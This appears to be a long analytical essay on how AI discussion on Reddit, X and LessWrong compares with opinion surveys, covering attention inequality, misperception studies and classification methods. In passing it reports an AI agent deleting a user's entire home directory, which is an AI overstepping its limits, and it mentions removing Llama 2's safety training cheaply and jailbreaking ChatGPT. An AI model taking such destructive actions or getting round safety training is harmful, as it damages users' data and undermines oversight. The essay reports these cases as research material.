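A few accounts can dominate attention even when posting is widely spread. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 tweets by 8,148 users in the first eight days of March 2026, an average of about two each. The top 1% of users received 61.5% of all engagement, meaning reactions such as likes and reposts, and the top 10% received 96.2%. Media accounts got more engagement per tweet than others. Platforms often use engagement to decide what to show next, although it doesn't measure views, since many people read without reacting.

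Part of the inequality comes from follower counts. In Pew's 2021 data, the most active quarter of users had 230 followers, compared with 29 for the rest. *r* and *m* will often rise together, because people who post constantly also build up audiences. A single repost can increase *m* more than years of building an audience. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory*, from the University of Bath, cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Rupert Lowe, a British politician with about a third as many followers on X as Nigel Farage. Eight of Lowe's posts that Elon Musk reshared received more than 10 million views. Paid promotion can also increase *m*.

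Ranking algorithms are probably only part of the explanation, though people often blame them for all of this. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content as one of three common misperceptions. The alternative is that people mostly find such content because they follow or look for it. The formula is the same whatever the reason some posts get more readers, but the reason matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because changing the algorithm will not help much if readers go looking for the same accounts anyway.

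*What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a more modest remedy from the iceberg paper, which is to show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. A reader who sees that 400 people shared a post and 90,000 scrolled past it can tell that nearly everyone was silent, but not what the silent people think.

### What readers conclude

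The large share of posts that comes from a few active users misleads people only if they don't correct for it. The best evidence that they don't is in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), which reports three surveys of 1,090 US adults in total, all from an opt-in panel with quotas for age, sex, race and ethnicity. Respondents read how an earlier study had used software to detect severely toxic comments on Reddit, then guessed what share of active accounts had posted at least one in 18 months. On average they guessed 43%, when the true figure was 3.1%.

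Those 3.1% of accounts wrote 33.3% of the content on Reddit, which implies an *r* of about 15.6. In the first survey, respondents guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of the content, which was nearly right, but also that 38% of accounts were toxic. Lee and colleagues conclude that people see roughly how much such content there is but wrongly assume that many different people wrote it, and so mistake *S* for *f*.

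The size of the error depends heavily on what counts as toxic. The 3.1% figure includes only accounts with a comment that, according to the software, nine readers in ten would find severely toxic. When the researchers lowered the threshold to five in ten, 33.1% of accounts qualified, and the gap between the guessed and actual shares shrank from 38 percentage points to 8. But respondents seemed to understand the stricter definition. In the second survey, 185 people accurately sorted sample comments into toxic and non-toxic, and all but eight still guessed too high.

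It is less clear that social media caused the mistake. The 33.3% includes every comment by those accounts, even harmless ones, so respondents had not been looking at a feed that was one-third toxic. People who spent more time on Reddit were no more or less accurate than others. Respondents also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news (the true figure was 8.5%) and that 37% had shared ten or more false articles (the true figure was under 0.5%). Their guesses stayed around 40% while the true figures varied widely, so they seem to have picked a number near the middle because they didn't know. The researchers mention this tendency.

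Correcting the mistake had some effect. In the third survey, 611 people either learned the true figures or read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country, but they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general.

Readers also misjudge how strongly other people feel. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues messaged people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about US politics in 2020 and asked how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets without the writers' names and rated the writers' outrage. In three studies, with 110, 190 and 350 observers, the observers' ratings were about 0.6 points higher than the writers' own on a seven-point scale. There was no such gap for happiness. Observers who used social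 media more to follow politics tended to overestimate outrage more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

The researchers then built two mock Twitter feeds. The people who wrote the tweets had reported equal outrage in both feeds, but observers had greatly overrated the outrage in one feed's tweets and judged the other's fairly accurately. The researchers showed each of 600 people one of the feeds. Those who saw the overrated tweets put the group's outrage at 5.82, while those who saw the other feed put it at 3.53. Observers who had judged the same overrated tweets one at a time gave them an average of only 5.30, so people seem to give the angriest posts extra weight when they judge a crowd. In a further experiment with 1,200 people, the overrated feed also made the group look more politically extreme and more hostile to the other side.

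Because Brady and colleagues chose tweets that people had misread, the difference between the two feeds shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in an ordinary feed. They could not fully determine whether readers had misread calm people or people had written more angrily than they felt. They also had no measure of how outraged the group as a whole really was. Still, their result suggests that readers can overestimate how strongly people feel even when they correctly judge how many hold a view, a possibility the visible-share formula leaves out.

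### What people think others think about AI

These studies cover politics, toxic comments and false news, not AI. Anger and party loyalty are probably stronger in those areas than in most conversations about AI. The calculation of visible share applies to any subject, but the values of *r* and *m* for one subject do not carry over to another.

No published study appears to have measured how well people estimate each other's views on the risks of AI. The closest is *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), which combines a survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments of about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive other people were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. If the gloomiest posts were the most visible, one would expect this underestimation. But the research was about adopting AI rather than its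 risks, and participants could have formed their low estimates from films, newspapers or colleagues rather than online posts.

Other researchers have asked people to estimate how much others use AI, with mixed results. Students in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) thought that 64.5% of their peers regularly used it for schoolwork, close to the 62.0% who reported using it at least occasionally. In *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), 148 students on a programming course overestimated how often their classmates used language models. Setionago's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI writing tools more than they would themselves. Students can partly see whether their classmates use a chatbot, but not whether those classmates are afraid of it.

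Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for a shared mistake about what most other people think. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that social media produces it by making extreme norms look normal. Lee and colleagues found an example of pluralistic ignorance in their third survey, where respondents wanted less harmful content online but underestimated how many other Americans wanted the same.

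Pluralistic ignorance can also hide a majority. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a representative survey of 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but 80–90% of Americans underestimated that support. The same could be true of worry about AI, with most people uneasy but assuming that others are not. But it is hard to predict whether people will underestimate or overestimate how common a view is, even on a single topic. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in seven of 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots thought climate change was mainly human-caused, by 12 points in Brazil, for example. People in the other four overestimated it, by 17 points in China, for example.

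### Whether active users are ahead of everyone else

Even so, someone could defend reading the posts on the grounds that people who post constantly about AI follow it closely, so they may notice dangers first and already hold the opinions that everyone else will hold in a few years. Spiral-of-silence researchers call people who speak up while they are still in the minority the "avant-garde".

Some evidence suggests that online opinion can move first. *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation* (2021) compares tweets and polls on Brexit and estimates that Twitter was about 16 days ahead of the polls, or 14 after allowing for the time that polling takes. The study only tested lags from 0 to 23 days, so it seems it could not have found that Twitter was behind. Two weeks' notice is useful in the last month of a campaign, but it does not show that a fringe opinion will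 become a common one.

Researchers at the University of Bath traced discussion of mass deportations in the UK from a handful of far-right accounts on X in November 2024 to right-wing politicians such as Lowe, and then to members of the party Reform UK. They warn against drawing firm conclusions about cause from social media data. The case is also about what politicians took up, and voters' opinions may not have changed.

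Looking back at successes is a poor test, because people remember the fringe ideas that spread and forget the many that didn't. Even a good statistical match can fail to last. *New and emerging forms of data and technologies* (2022) describes a finding that tweets containing the word "jobs" closely tracked surveys of consumer confidence. A later study found no such evidence and called the earlier match a "chance occurrence". The same review describes cases where social media did better than surveys, such as monitoring reactions to new products and visits to a Finnish national park, but in those cases the researchers wanted to know about the people who were posting.

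Posts and survey answers may also measure different things. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) links some respondents' survey answers on Donald Trump and Covid-19 measures to their own tweets, and finds that the two contain different information even when they come from the same person. If a person's tweets don't reliably show how that person would answer a survey now, they are unlikely to predict how a stranger would answer one in three years.

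To test whether online debate about AI is an early indicator of public opinion, researchers could record the share of visible posts that express some view now and name in advance the poll that should later move towards it. Pew's and Quinnipiac's polls show such different trends that anyone who chose the poll afterwards could claim either that the online debate had predicted public opinion or that it had been wrong. Even if the forecast came true, a legislator who had relied on the posts at the start would have been wrong about what voters thought at the time.

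## How AI discussion on Reddit and X compares with surveys

Researchers who study AI discussion on Reddit or X must first choose which posts to collect, and that choice largely determines which worries they find. Pollsters can draw people at random from a population, but nobody has a complete list of posts about AI to draw from. A count of worries in posts therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers searched.

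### What Reddit users complain about

For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of harm from AI. The model flagged 575,000 posts and sorted them into categories, often more than one per post. User frustration was the most common, at 45% of flagged posts, followed by inaccuracies (16%) and psychological distress (14%). About 13% concerned privacy. One writer had used a chatbot as a therapist and, even after deleting the account, was terrified that the conversations would leak.

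More than 70% of the flagged posts described harm to the writer. Posts about environmental damage or the concentration of power were too rare to have their own category. But the selection rules may have excluded some collective worries. The researchers kept hypothetical discussions of harm only if they clearly expressed distress, such as anxiety or dread. That rule would exclude a calm argument that AI could cause extinction, even though it would include a post from someone losing sleep over the possibility. The study therefore can't show how much Reddit users discuss existential risk.

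Rowe and colleagues also chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of AI harm posts in May and June 2026, so their figure of one flagged post in ten is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole. A town's forum where one post in fifty is about a planned data centre would probably not make the list. Choosing forums this way also favours those where people were complaining about AI at the end of the 18 months and leaves out those that had lost interest by then, which probably explains part of the rise in harm posts over that period.

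The model also misclassified some posts. The accuracy figures from a check of 100 posts imply that 35 of the 50 it flagged described an AI harm, as did one of the 50 it didn't flag. At those rates, it would have found about 400,000 harm posts across the whole collection and missed about 100,000, although the second estimate is based on a single post.

Another analyst searched Reddit for 40 phrases, including "AI safety", "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs", between January 29 and March 1, 2026. Removing off-topic forums left 6,374 posts, which software grouped by similarity into 23 interpretable clusters. The largest held only about 10% of the posts. The most negative clusters were about job replacement, AI-generated spam, broken trust in particular AI companies, cheating and other misuse in schools, and displaced creative workers. Posts about regulation and business adoption were close to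 neutral.

The analyst's conclusion that Reddit users care most about immediate problems, not existential ones, may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The analyst searched for 40 different phrases, which would turn up a wide range of topics whatever users cared about most, and a search for "AI replace jobs" is bound to find posts about jobs. The tone of the clusters doesn't show how worried users are either, because people can write calmly about a danger they consider very serious.

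### Forums about AI and forums about work

Some researchers study whole forums instead of searching for phrases. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* covers two, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. People join those forums because they are worried, so their posts can show how they describe their worries but not how common those worries are.

*Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) tracks discussion in 26 AI-related forums from 2005 to early 2023. Among their members, who were interested enough in AI to join a forum about it, discussion of self-driving cars faded, discussion of AI and civilisation returned after a lull, and workplace replacement emerged as a new topic.

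Occupational forums are a better source because their members joined to talk about work, not AI. *AI as a threat?* (2025) covers 72 of these forums from 2009 to 2024, for occupations ranging from actuaries to firefighters. Many members worried about losing their jobs to AI, but they also increasingly used it and said it made them more productive. People whose work relies heavily on mathematics and problem-solving were less worried about being replaced. Estimates of what would have happened without ChatGPT, based on comparison cases, indicate that its release also changed opinion.

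This mixture fits the surveys fairly well, since most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but far fewer worry about their own. Still, an occupational forum can't show whether people worry more about jobs than about privacy or fraud, because members go there to discuss their jobs.

Online posts match surveys less clearly on health care. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kendall Roundtree, who found concern about both employment and AI-driven health care on Reddit and Quora, a question-and-answer site. The posts are compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that Americans are almost evenly divided on AI in health care, but someone who read only the posts could easily miss that about half of Americans are hopeful about it.

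### What prominent Twitter accounts discussed

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 1.39 million tweets, 371,312 newspaper articles and 57 interviews. They collected texts containing AI-related terms such as "chatbot" and "big data", and used software to find groups of words with related meanings. Job replacement was a topic in both tweets and newspapers. Existential risk was a topic on Twitter, with words such as "singularity" and "wipe out". Tweets focused relatively more on social issues, such as European law, and newspapers on the components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices.

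The sample included only tweets from verified accounts, up to April 2023. Many of those accounts belonged to organisations, journalists and other public figures, so their tweets are poor evidence of what ordinary users thought. The researchers found similar topics, with more noise, in tweets from unverified accounts, but this doesn't show that both groups held the same opinions.

The interviews don't make up for this, because the researchers found the interviewees, all AI professionals, through LinkedIn events. They had worked in AI for nine years on average, and 77% were men. When they discussed moral questions, they tended to emphasise either AI's benefits or its risks. Ordinary Americans seem more ambivalent, since many tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* also cites a Pew comparison in which AI experts were significantly more optimistic than the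 public about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education.

### Studies that used both posts and surveys

*Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combines surveys of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 with a language-processing analysis of about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. In the surveys, 89% of respondents were concerned about changes to the work people do, 87% about privacy, 87% about cyber-attacks, 86% about services becoming less human and 82% about job losses. Only 12% had confidence in how the government managed cybersecurity, and 13% in how it managed privacy. Concern about risks remained constant, while people saw slightly more benefits, such as greater efficiency.

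Survey respondents and Twitter users were both concerned about AI's risks, but Twitter users also raised ethics and the use of algorithms, which they saw as a "threat cloud". People who tweet about AI may care more about ethics than other people do, or many survey respondents may have cared about it too but had no question that let them say so. An open-ended survey question could have helped distinguish these explanations.

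The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because when more than 80% of respondents are concerned about every risk on a list, almost any worried tweet will match the survey. The five survey figures are also so close together that they barely show which risk matters most to people. Tweets can help show this because their writers chose the subject, but even 7.5 million tweets can't establish that, say, 87% of the population is concerned about a risk. All this evidence predates ChatGPT, which gave many more people direct experience of AI to write about.

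The paper on self-driving cars, *Using Data from Reddit, Public Deliberation, and Surveys to Measure Public Opinion*, added a third method, public deliberation. Organisers give a group of citizens information about a subject, have them discuss it and then ask for their opinions. The researchers found that Reddit helped them learn more about issues that surveys had already uncovered. For example, a survey might show that people worry about safety, and a lorry driver on Reddit might explain what could go wrong at a loading dock.

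*Measuring public opinion about autonomous vehicles using data from Reddit* (Chen and Tomblin, 2020) compared Reddit discussion with surveys and public deliberation, and found more specialists on Reddit. Reddit users may differ from survey respondents because they know more about the subject or because they are a different kind of person. Deliberation can help separate these explanations. If ordinary citizens start to sound like Reddit users once they have learned about self-driving cars, knowledge probably explains much of the difference. If they don't, the explanation is more likely to be who chooses to post. Chen and Tomblin released their data and code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. But a self-driving car is a specific product, and people may disagree much more about what they mean by "AI".

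### Why sentiment scores are not opinion shares

Sentiment analysis software rates how positive or negative a text sounds. VADER, a common tool, scores each post from −1 to +1 using a set of rules and a list of words with positive or negative values. An average score can't be converted into the share of people who hold a positive or negative view. If 60 posts score −0.2 and 40 score +0.6, the average is +0.12, although most of the posts are negative.

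*Cross-Platform Framing of AI Ethics* (2025) compares VADER sentiment scores for Twitter and Reddit posts found by searching for phrases such as "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "tech accountability". Twitter scores clustered towards both extremes (standard deviation 0.65), while Reddit scores clustered near zero (0.45). The researchers attribute the difference to Twitter's short, fast posts and Reddit's longer discussions.

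That explanation is plausible, but the data are too weak to support much. The paper gives two sample sizes, 300 and 200 posts per platform, and two different medians for each platform. Its search phrases also favour people who discuss AI in the language of ethics and policy, so the sample might miss someone who writes that they lost their job to a chatbot. The paper acknowledges that a neutral average for Reddit could hide forums with strongly opposed views.

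Sentiment scores also don't show what a post is negative about. An attack on people who want to ban AI may score as negative even though the writer loves AI. VADER can also miss sarcasm. Stance detection is better because it identifies whether the writer is for or against something specific. For example, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies tweets as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards ChatGPT and its impact.

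Even people can find it hard to judge a writer's stance. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* compares people's tweets with their own survey answers. Researchers judged the stance of 1,372 tweets by 1,129 Americans. Leaving out neutral answers, about 30% of the people they judged to be in favour of masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in the survey. Some had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, including people who had resisted vaccination and later tweeted about getting vaccinated. But a person's tweets and survey answers disagreed more often than two of their survey answers given a similar time apart. The researchers had balanced the sample between supporters and opponents, so the error rate in an ordinary sample could be quite different.

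Their most important finding for AI is that they almost never recognised people who were neutral in the survey. They suggest that people tend to tweet after making up their minds. If the same happened with AI, online debate would leave out much of the middle of public opinion. In Pew's 2026 survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. Without the last group, the share who were more concerned would rise to 85%, making the country look much less divided than it is.

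Complaints are easy to misread for a similar reason. Some parents in that study complained about homeschooling during lockdowns but supported the lockdowns themselves. Likewise, many of the frustrated chatbot users Rowe and colleagues found may want a better chatbot rather than less AI.

Counting posts adds further errors. A person or bot that posts 50 times is counted 50 times. Reddit also has users in 180 countries, and Rowe and colleagues note that it over-represents people who are young, male, American and highly educated. Researchers could weight posts to correct for this if they knew each writer's age and country, but Reddit posts don't usually include those details.

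Researchers need to compare posts about AI with a survey from the same country, because people's concerns differ from place to place. Mohammadi and Maghsoudi (2025), in *Bridging perspectives on artificial intelligence*, found that social media discussion in high-income countries emphasised ethics, governance and automation, while discussion in low-income regions was more about economic problems and access. For Canadian posts, researchers could use Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025), an online poll in which 50% called AI a threat to humanity and 37% an opportunity.

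### What a sound comparison would need

A sound comparison would count people rather than posts, starting with a random sample of the population. Researchers would ask each person for their opinions on AI and for permission to read their posts. They could then separate two kinds of distortion: how people who post differ from people who don't, and how what someone posts differs from what they tell a pollster.

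This would require a very large sample. In the survey behind the study of tweets about Trump and Covid-19, 14% of respondents provided a Twitter handle, and about 9% of those with valid handles had tweeted about vaccines, which is about 1.2% of all respondents. If the rates were similar for AI, researchers would need to survey about 32,000 people to find 400 who post about it, and the margin of error for those 400 would still be about 5 points.

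Researchers could instead estimate the opinions of individual social media users. *PoSSUM* (2025) describes a way to do this with language models, which infer each user's attitudes from their online activity, and argues that the resulting polls can measure public opinion as well as traditional methods. Treating each user as one respondent solves the problem of repeat posting, but the models have little evidence about users who never post.

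The questions have to match as well. Researchers should compare the topics people raise in posts with answers to an open-ended survey question from the same country and weeks. To compare positions, they should sort posts into the survey's answer categories, including a middle one. Differences in style can also mislead software that measures how similar two texts are, because a survey answer and an article may express the same idea in very different language. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), which compares artists' survey answers with public writing about AI art, controls for this. The study excludes Reddit and X, partly because of doubts about whether social media posts are a good proxy for public opinion.

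### Which public concerns appear on Reddit and X

None of the studies of AI posts meets all these conditions, so they can support only a rough comparison with surveys:

| Concern | When pollsters ask | On Reddit and X |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs (Pew) | A recurring worry in several kinds of forum and on Twitter |
| Privacy | 87% concerned (Kouloukoui and colleagues) | About 13% of Reddit posts about AI harms (Rowe and colleagues) |
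| Human survival | 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac) | A distinct topic on Twitter, but no reliable estimate of its share |
| Data centres | 65% of Americans oppose one in their community (Quinnipiac) | Environmental harm rare in Reddit posts about AI harms |
| Mixed feelings | 37% of Americans equally concerned and excited (Pew) | Hard to detect in posts |

The percentages for privacy are not in conflict, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of posts.

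Fear of losing control of AI takes different forms in surveys and on Reddit. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and compared the answers with interviews of 100 prominent people in the field. The survey participants came from an opt-in panel and were matched to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. These participants feared AI getting out of control, while the prominent people put more emphasis on regulation. In the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, loss of control usually meant a smaller problem that people can describe from experience, such as an AI agent deleting a user's entire home directory, rather than a permanent loss of human control, which they can only imagine.

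Reddit reveals new problems much faster than surveys do. Posts about grief over a discontinued AI companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues could see the reaction within days. But more than half of the 8,500 such posts came from just three forums, so they show that some users were distressed but not how many.

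In probability surveys, Americans are more negative than positive about AI. *Dream machine* (2026) is wrong about the direction of American opinion when it argues that a loud minority produces the backlash while most people quietly use AI. It cites a survey of 26 countries in which 55% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The argument may still be right about boycotts and angry comments.

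Both sides can find support because people understand "AI" differently. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 US adults in October 2025, in which 50% agreed and 20% disagreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Follow-up interviews showed that people who thought about their daily experience had answered almost the opposite way from people who thought about society.

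Reddit and X are therefore useful for learning what problems AI users run into, how they talk about their work and how they react to new products. They are much less useful for estimating how many people are worried, and they tend to miss mixed feelings and fears that people rarely have a reason to post about. A pollster could use the posts about lost AI companions to write a survey question, but only the survey could show whether the problem extends beyond a few forums.

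## How specialist forums differ from the public

People who complain about AI on Reddit mostly describe harm to themselves. On specialist forums about AI risk, people write long arguments about the harm that more powerful systems might do to everyone. LessWrong is the best documented of these forums, and its users differ from the general population in age, sex, education and occupation.

### Who uses LessWrong

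LessWrong users have surveyed one another in most years since 2009. In 2023, 558 people responded. Their median age was 29, 89.3% gave their sex at birth as male, and 56.5% worked or studied in computing. About two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and half lived in the United States. The 2024 survey had 279 respondents and similar results, with a median age of 31, 91.6% male at birth and 57.7% in computing. Only 15.4% worked or studied in AI, less than half the share in programming and other practical computing jobs.

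These respondents selected themselves. The invitation to the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) calls the demographic results "our best view" of who uses the site, but anyone who saw the link could take part, including people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent". (Rationalists here are the community that grew up around LessWrong.) In 2024, 27% of respondents said that at least one of their posts had made the front page. The organiser did not believe this was true of users in general and attributed it to who takes the survey. The results therefore probably describe committed members better than casual readers, though this matters less when the question is who writes the posts.

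*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares readers of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog popular with LessWrong users, with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults.

| | ACX readers, 2025 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Male | 88% | 45% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 88% | 36% |
| Not religious | 77% | 27% |
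| Democrats | 65% | 28% |
| Republicans | 10% | 26% |

The author relied heavily on AI-written code and tells readers to be suspicious of the analysis. Men are under-represented in the national column, so the author probably didn't weight the data. But weighting would move these figures by a few points, and most of the gaps are far larger.

In the same comparison, 68% of the public and 43% of the blog's readers were worried about AI, but the General Social Survey asked about AI taking over many jobs, while the blog asked about existential risk, so the gap may not mean that the public worries more. The blog's readers were also divided, with 35% "not very" or "not at all" worried about existential risk. LessWrong users differ among themselves too. In 2024, 47% said they did not belong to the AI alignment community, the people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that humans intend.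 An alarming essay on LessWrong may therefore not reflect even what other LessWrong users think.

### How posts reach readers

A moderator reads each new user's first contribution to LessWrong and decides whether it meets the site's standards. Members then vote it up or down, and a higher score makes it more visible. Votes also change the author's score, called karma, and members with more karma cast stronger votes.

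Suppose four long-standing members, whose votes count for five points each, vote for a post, and twelve newcomers, whose votes count for one point each, vote against it. The post scores 20 − 12 = 8 points, although three-quarters of the voters disliked it. With equal votes, it would score −8. These weights are invented, but karma is very unequal. Among respondents to the 2024 survey, the median was 89 and the average was 1,161, because a few members had so much.

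Established members therefore have the most influence over how many people read a post and who gains the karma to influence later ones. They reward agreement, but the site's norms also favour clear reasoning, estimates of probability and a fair account of opposing arguments, so a careful essay against the majority view can do well. Two angry sentences from someone who has lost their job to AI probably won't do well, even if half the country feels the same way.

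Some of the same people run a more selective site, the AI Alignment Forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that people must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join. One way to do this is to publish a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but working on alignment professionally is not enough.

### From paperclips to misuse

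LessWrong users were debating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, long before most people had used a chatbot. One group of researchers examined how the debate changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They collected 884 posts tagged for AI risk and alignment from the year before the release and the year after.

After closely reading a small sample, the researchers divided the discussion into two categories. Posts about "abstract" risk discuss what a future superintelligence might do, such as kill everyone while turning all available matter into paperclips. Posts about "tangible" risk discuss how people could misuse existing systems, for example to write malware or build weapons. One post about tangible risk showed that anyone with a single graphics processor and less than $200 could undo the safety training of Llama 2, a language model its developer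 had released for download.

To sort all 884 posts, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each category. They then used a small language model to turn posts and examples into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. Each post received two scores, one per category:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest example + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32 examples

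The higher score decided the category. For long posts, the researchers scored the text in pieces and took the average.

Three people also classified 40 of the posts by hand and then settled on one answer for each. The software matched 85% of those answers, while any two of the people had initially agreed about 80% of the time. That is a respectable result, but with only 40 posts the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

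The share of posts in the tangible category rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% in the year after. The researchers' preferred analysis left out the 45% of posts that the software was least sure about and measured how far the rest leaned towards one category. The average lean shifted by 0.41 standard deviations, which falls between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average post after the release was more tangible than about 66% of the earlier posts. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 was followed by a smaller shift of 0.29, which was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the clearest posts.

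Part of the shift after ChatGPT may come from the method. One of the examples of tangible risk was "ChatGPT can be jailbroken to generate harmful content and bypass safety protocols." Posts written before ChatGPT existed couldn't name it, so later posts could score as more tangible simply for mentioning it. The formula makes this worse by giving most of the weight to the single closest example. Unlike random errors, which would tend to hide a real change, an error that favours later posts exaggerates it.

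The researchers also concluded that LessWrong is one shared discussion rather than two camps, because 94% of authors had written posts in both categories. That figure can't be right as they describe it, because 94% of the 454 authors in the original collection is 427, and fewer than 350 posts fell into the tangible category. It is therefore still unclear to what extent the same people write about both kinds of risk.

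If the shift is real, it brought LessWrong slightly closer to the public, since more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. But about 60% of the later posts were still about abstract risk. The study had no category for jobs, children or data centres, so the software would have put a post about unemployment into whichever category its wording resembled. The data stop in November 2023, so they don't cover any change in the discussion as AI systems improved over the next three years.

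### A community with its own ways of producing knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the people behind such forums work together. According to a summary by Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They traced this community through four activities: community building through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research and running prize competitions.

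They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence and starts following the forums. Career advice then leads the student to a job at a technology company, building language models by day and reading safety research on the forums in the evening. People who follow this path take the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Money also helped, including from a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which supported many of the community's projects in 2022 until the exchange went bankrupt.

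This account explains how a small group can develop a common language and keep recruiting. It doesn't show that the group is wrong, because economists and doctors also share training, journals and assumptions. It also doesn't measure how much members agree. The survey of ACX readers suggests considerable disagreement about existential risk, at least on the community's edges.

Ahmed and her colleagues distinguish this community from researchers and campaigners in "AI ethics", who emphasise harms that AI systems already cause. Many people see the two groups as opponents. A reporter who treats LessWrong as representative of AI experts would leave out the AI ethics group and most AI researchers.

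### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers far outnumber the members of specialist forums, although some people belong to both groups. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers to test whether public debate represents them. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Just over three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

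One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives in the media and policy.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though many LessWrong users would regard all three as closely related to existential risk. Together the four categories come to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, but the true total is probably somewhat lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Even in this broader sense, existential risk is a minority concern among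 AI researchers, though not an unusual one.

A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction might still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because it is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues take the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, but only 5% of them named it as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable.

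The study found that researchers and the British public worry about similar things. From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers were more optimistic about the benefits, with 87% thinking they at least balanced AI's risks, compared with 57% of the public. Under 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the British surveys took place a year earlier.

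The low response rate is a bigger weakness. The 4,260 respondents were about 4% of those invited, and people with strong feelings about AI and society were probably more likely to answer. The answers also date from the summer of 2024. AI systems have improved considerably since then, and researchers who thought loss of control was a remote possibility may have changed their minds.

### Experts are more hopeful than the public

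In 2024, Pew Research Center asked American AI experts and the American public whether AI would have a positive impact on various parts of life over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the experts as 1,013 US residents who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work related to AI.

| Area | US adults expecting a positive impact | AI experts expecting a positive impact |
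|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| School education | 24% | 61% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

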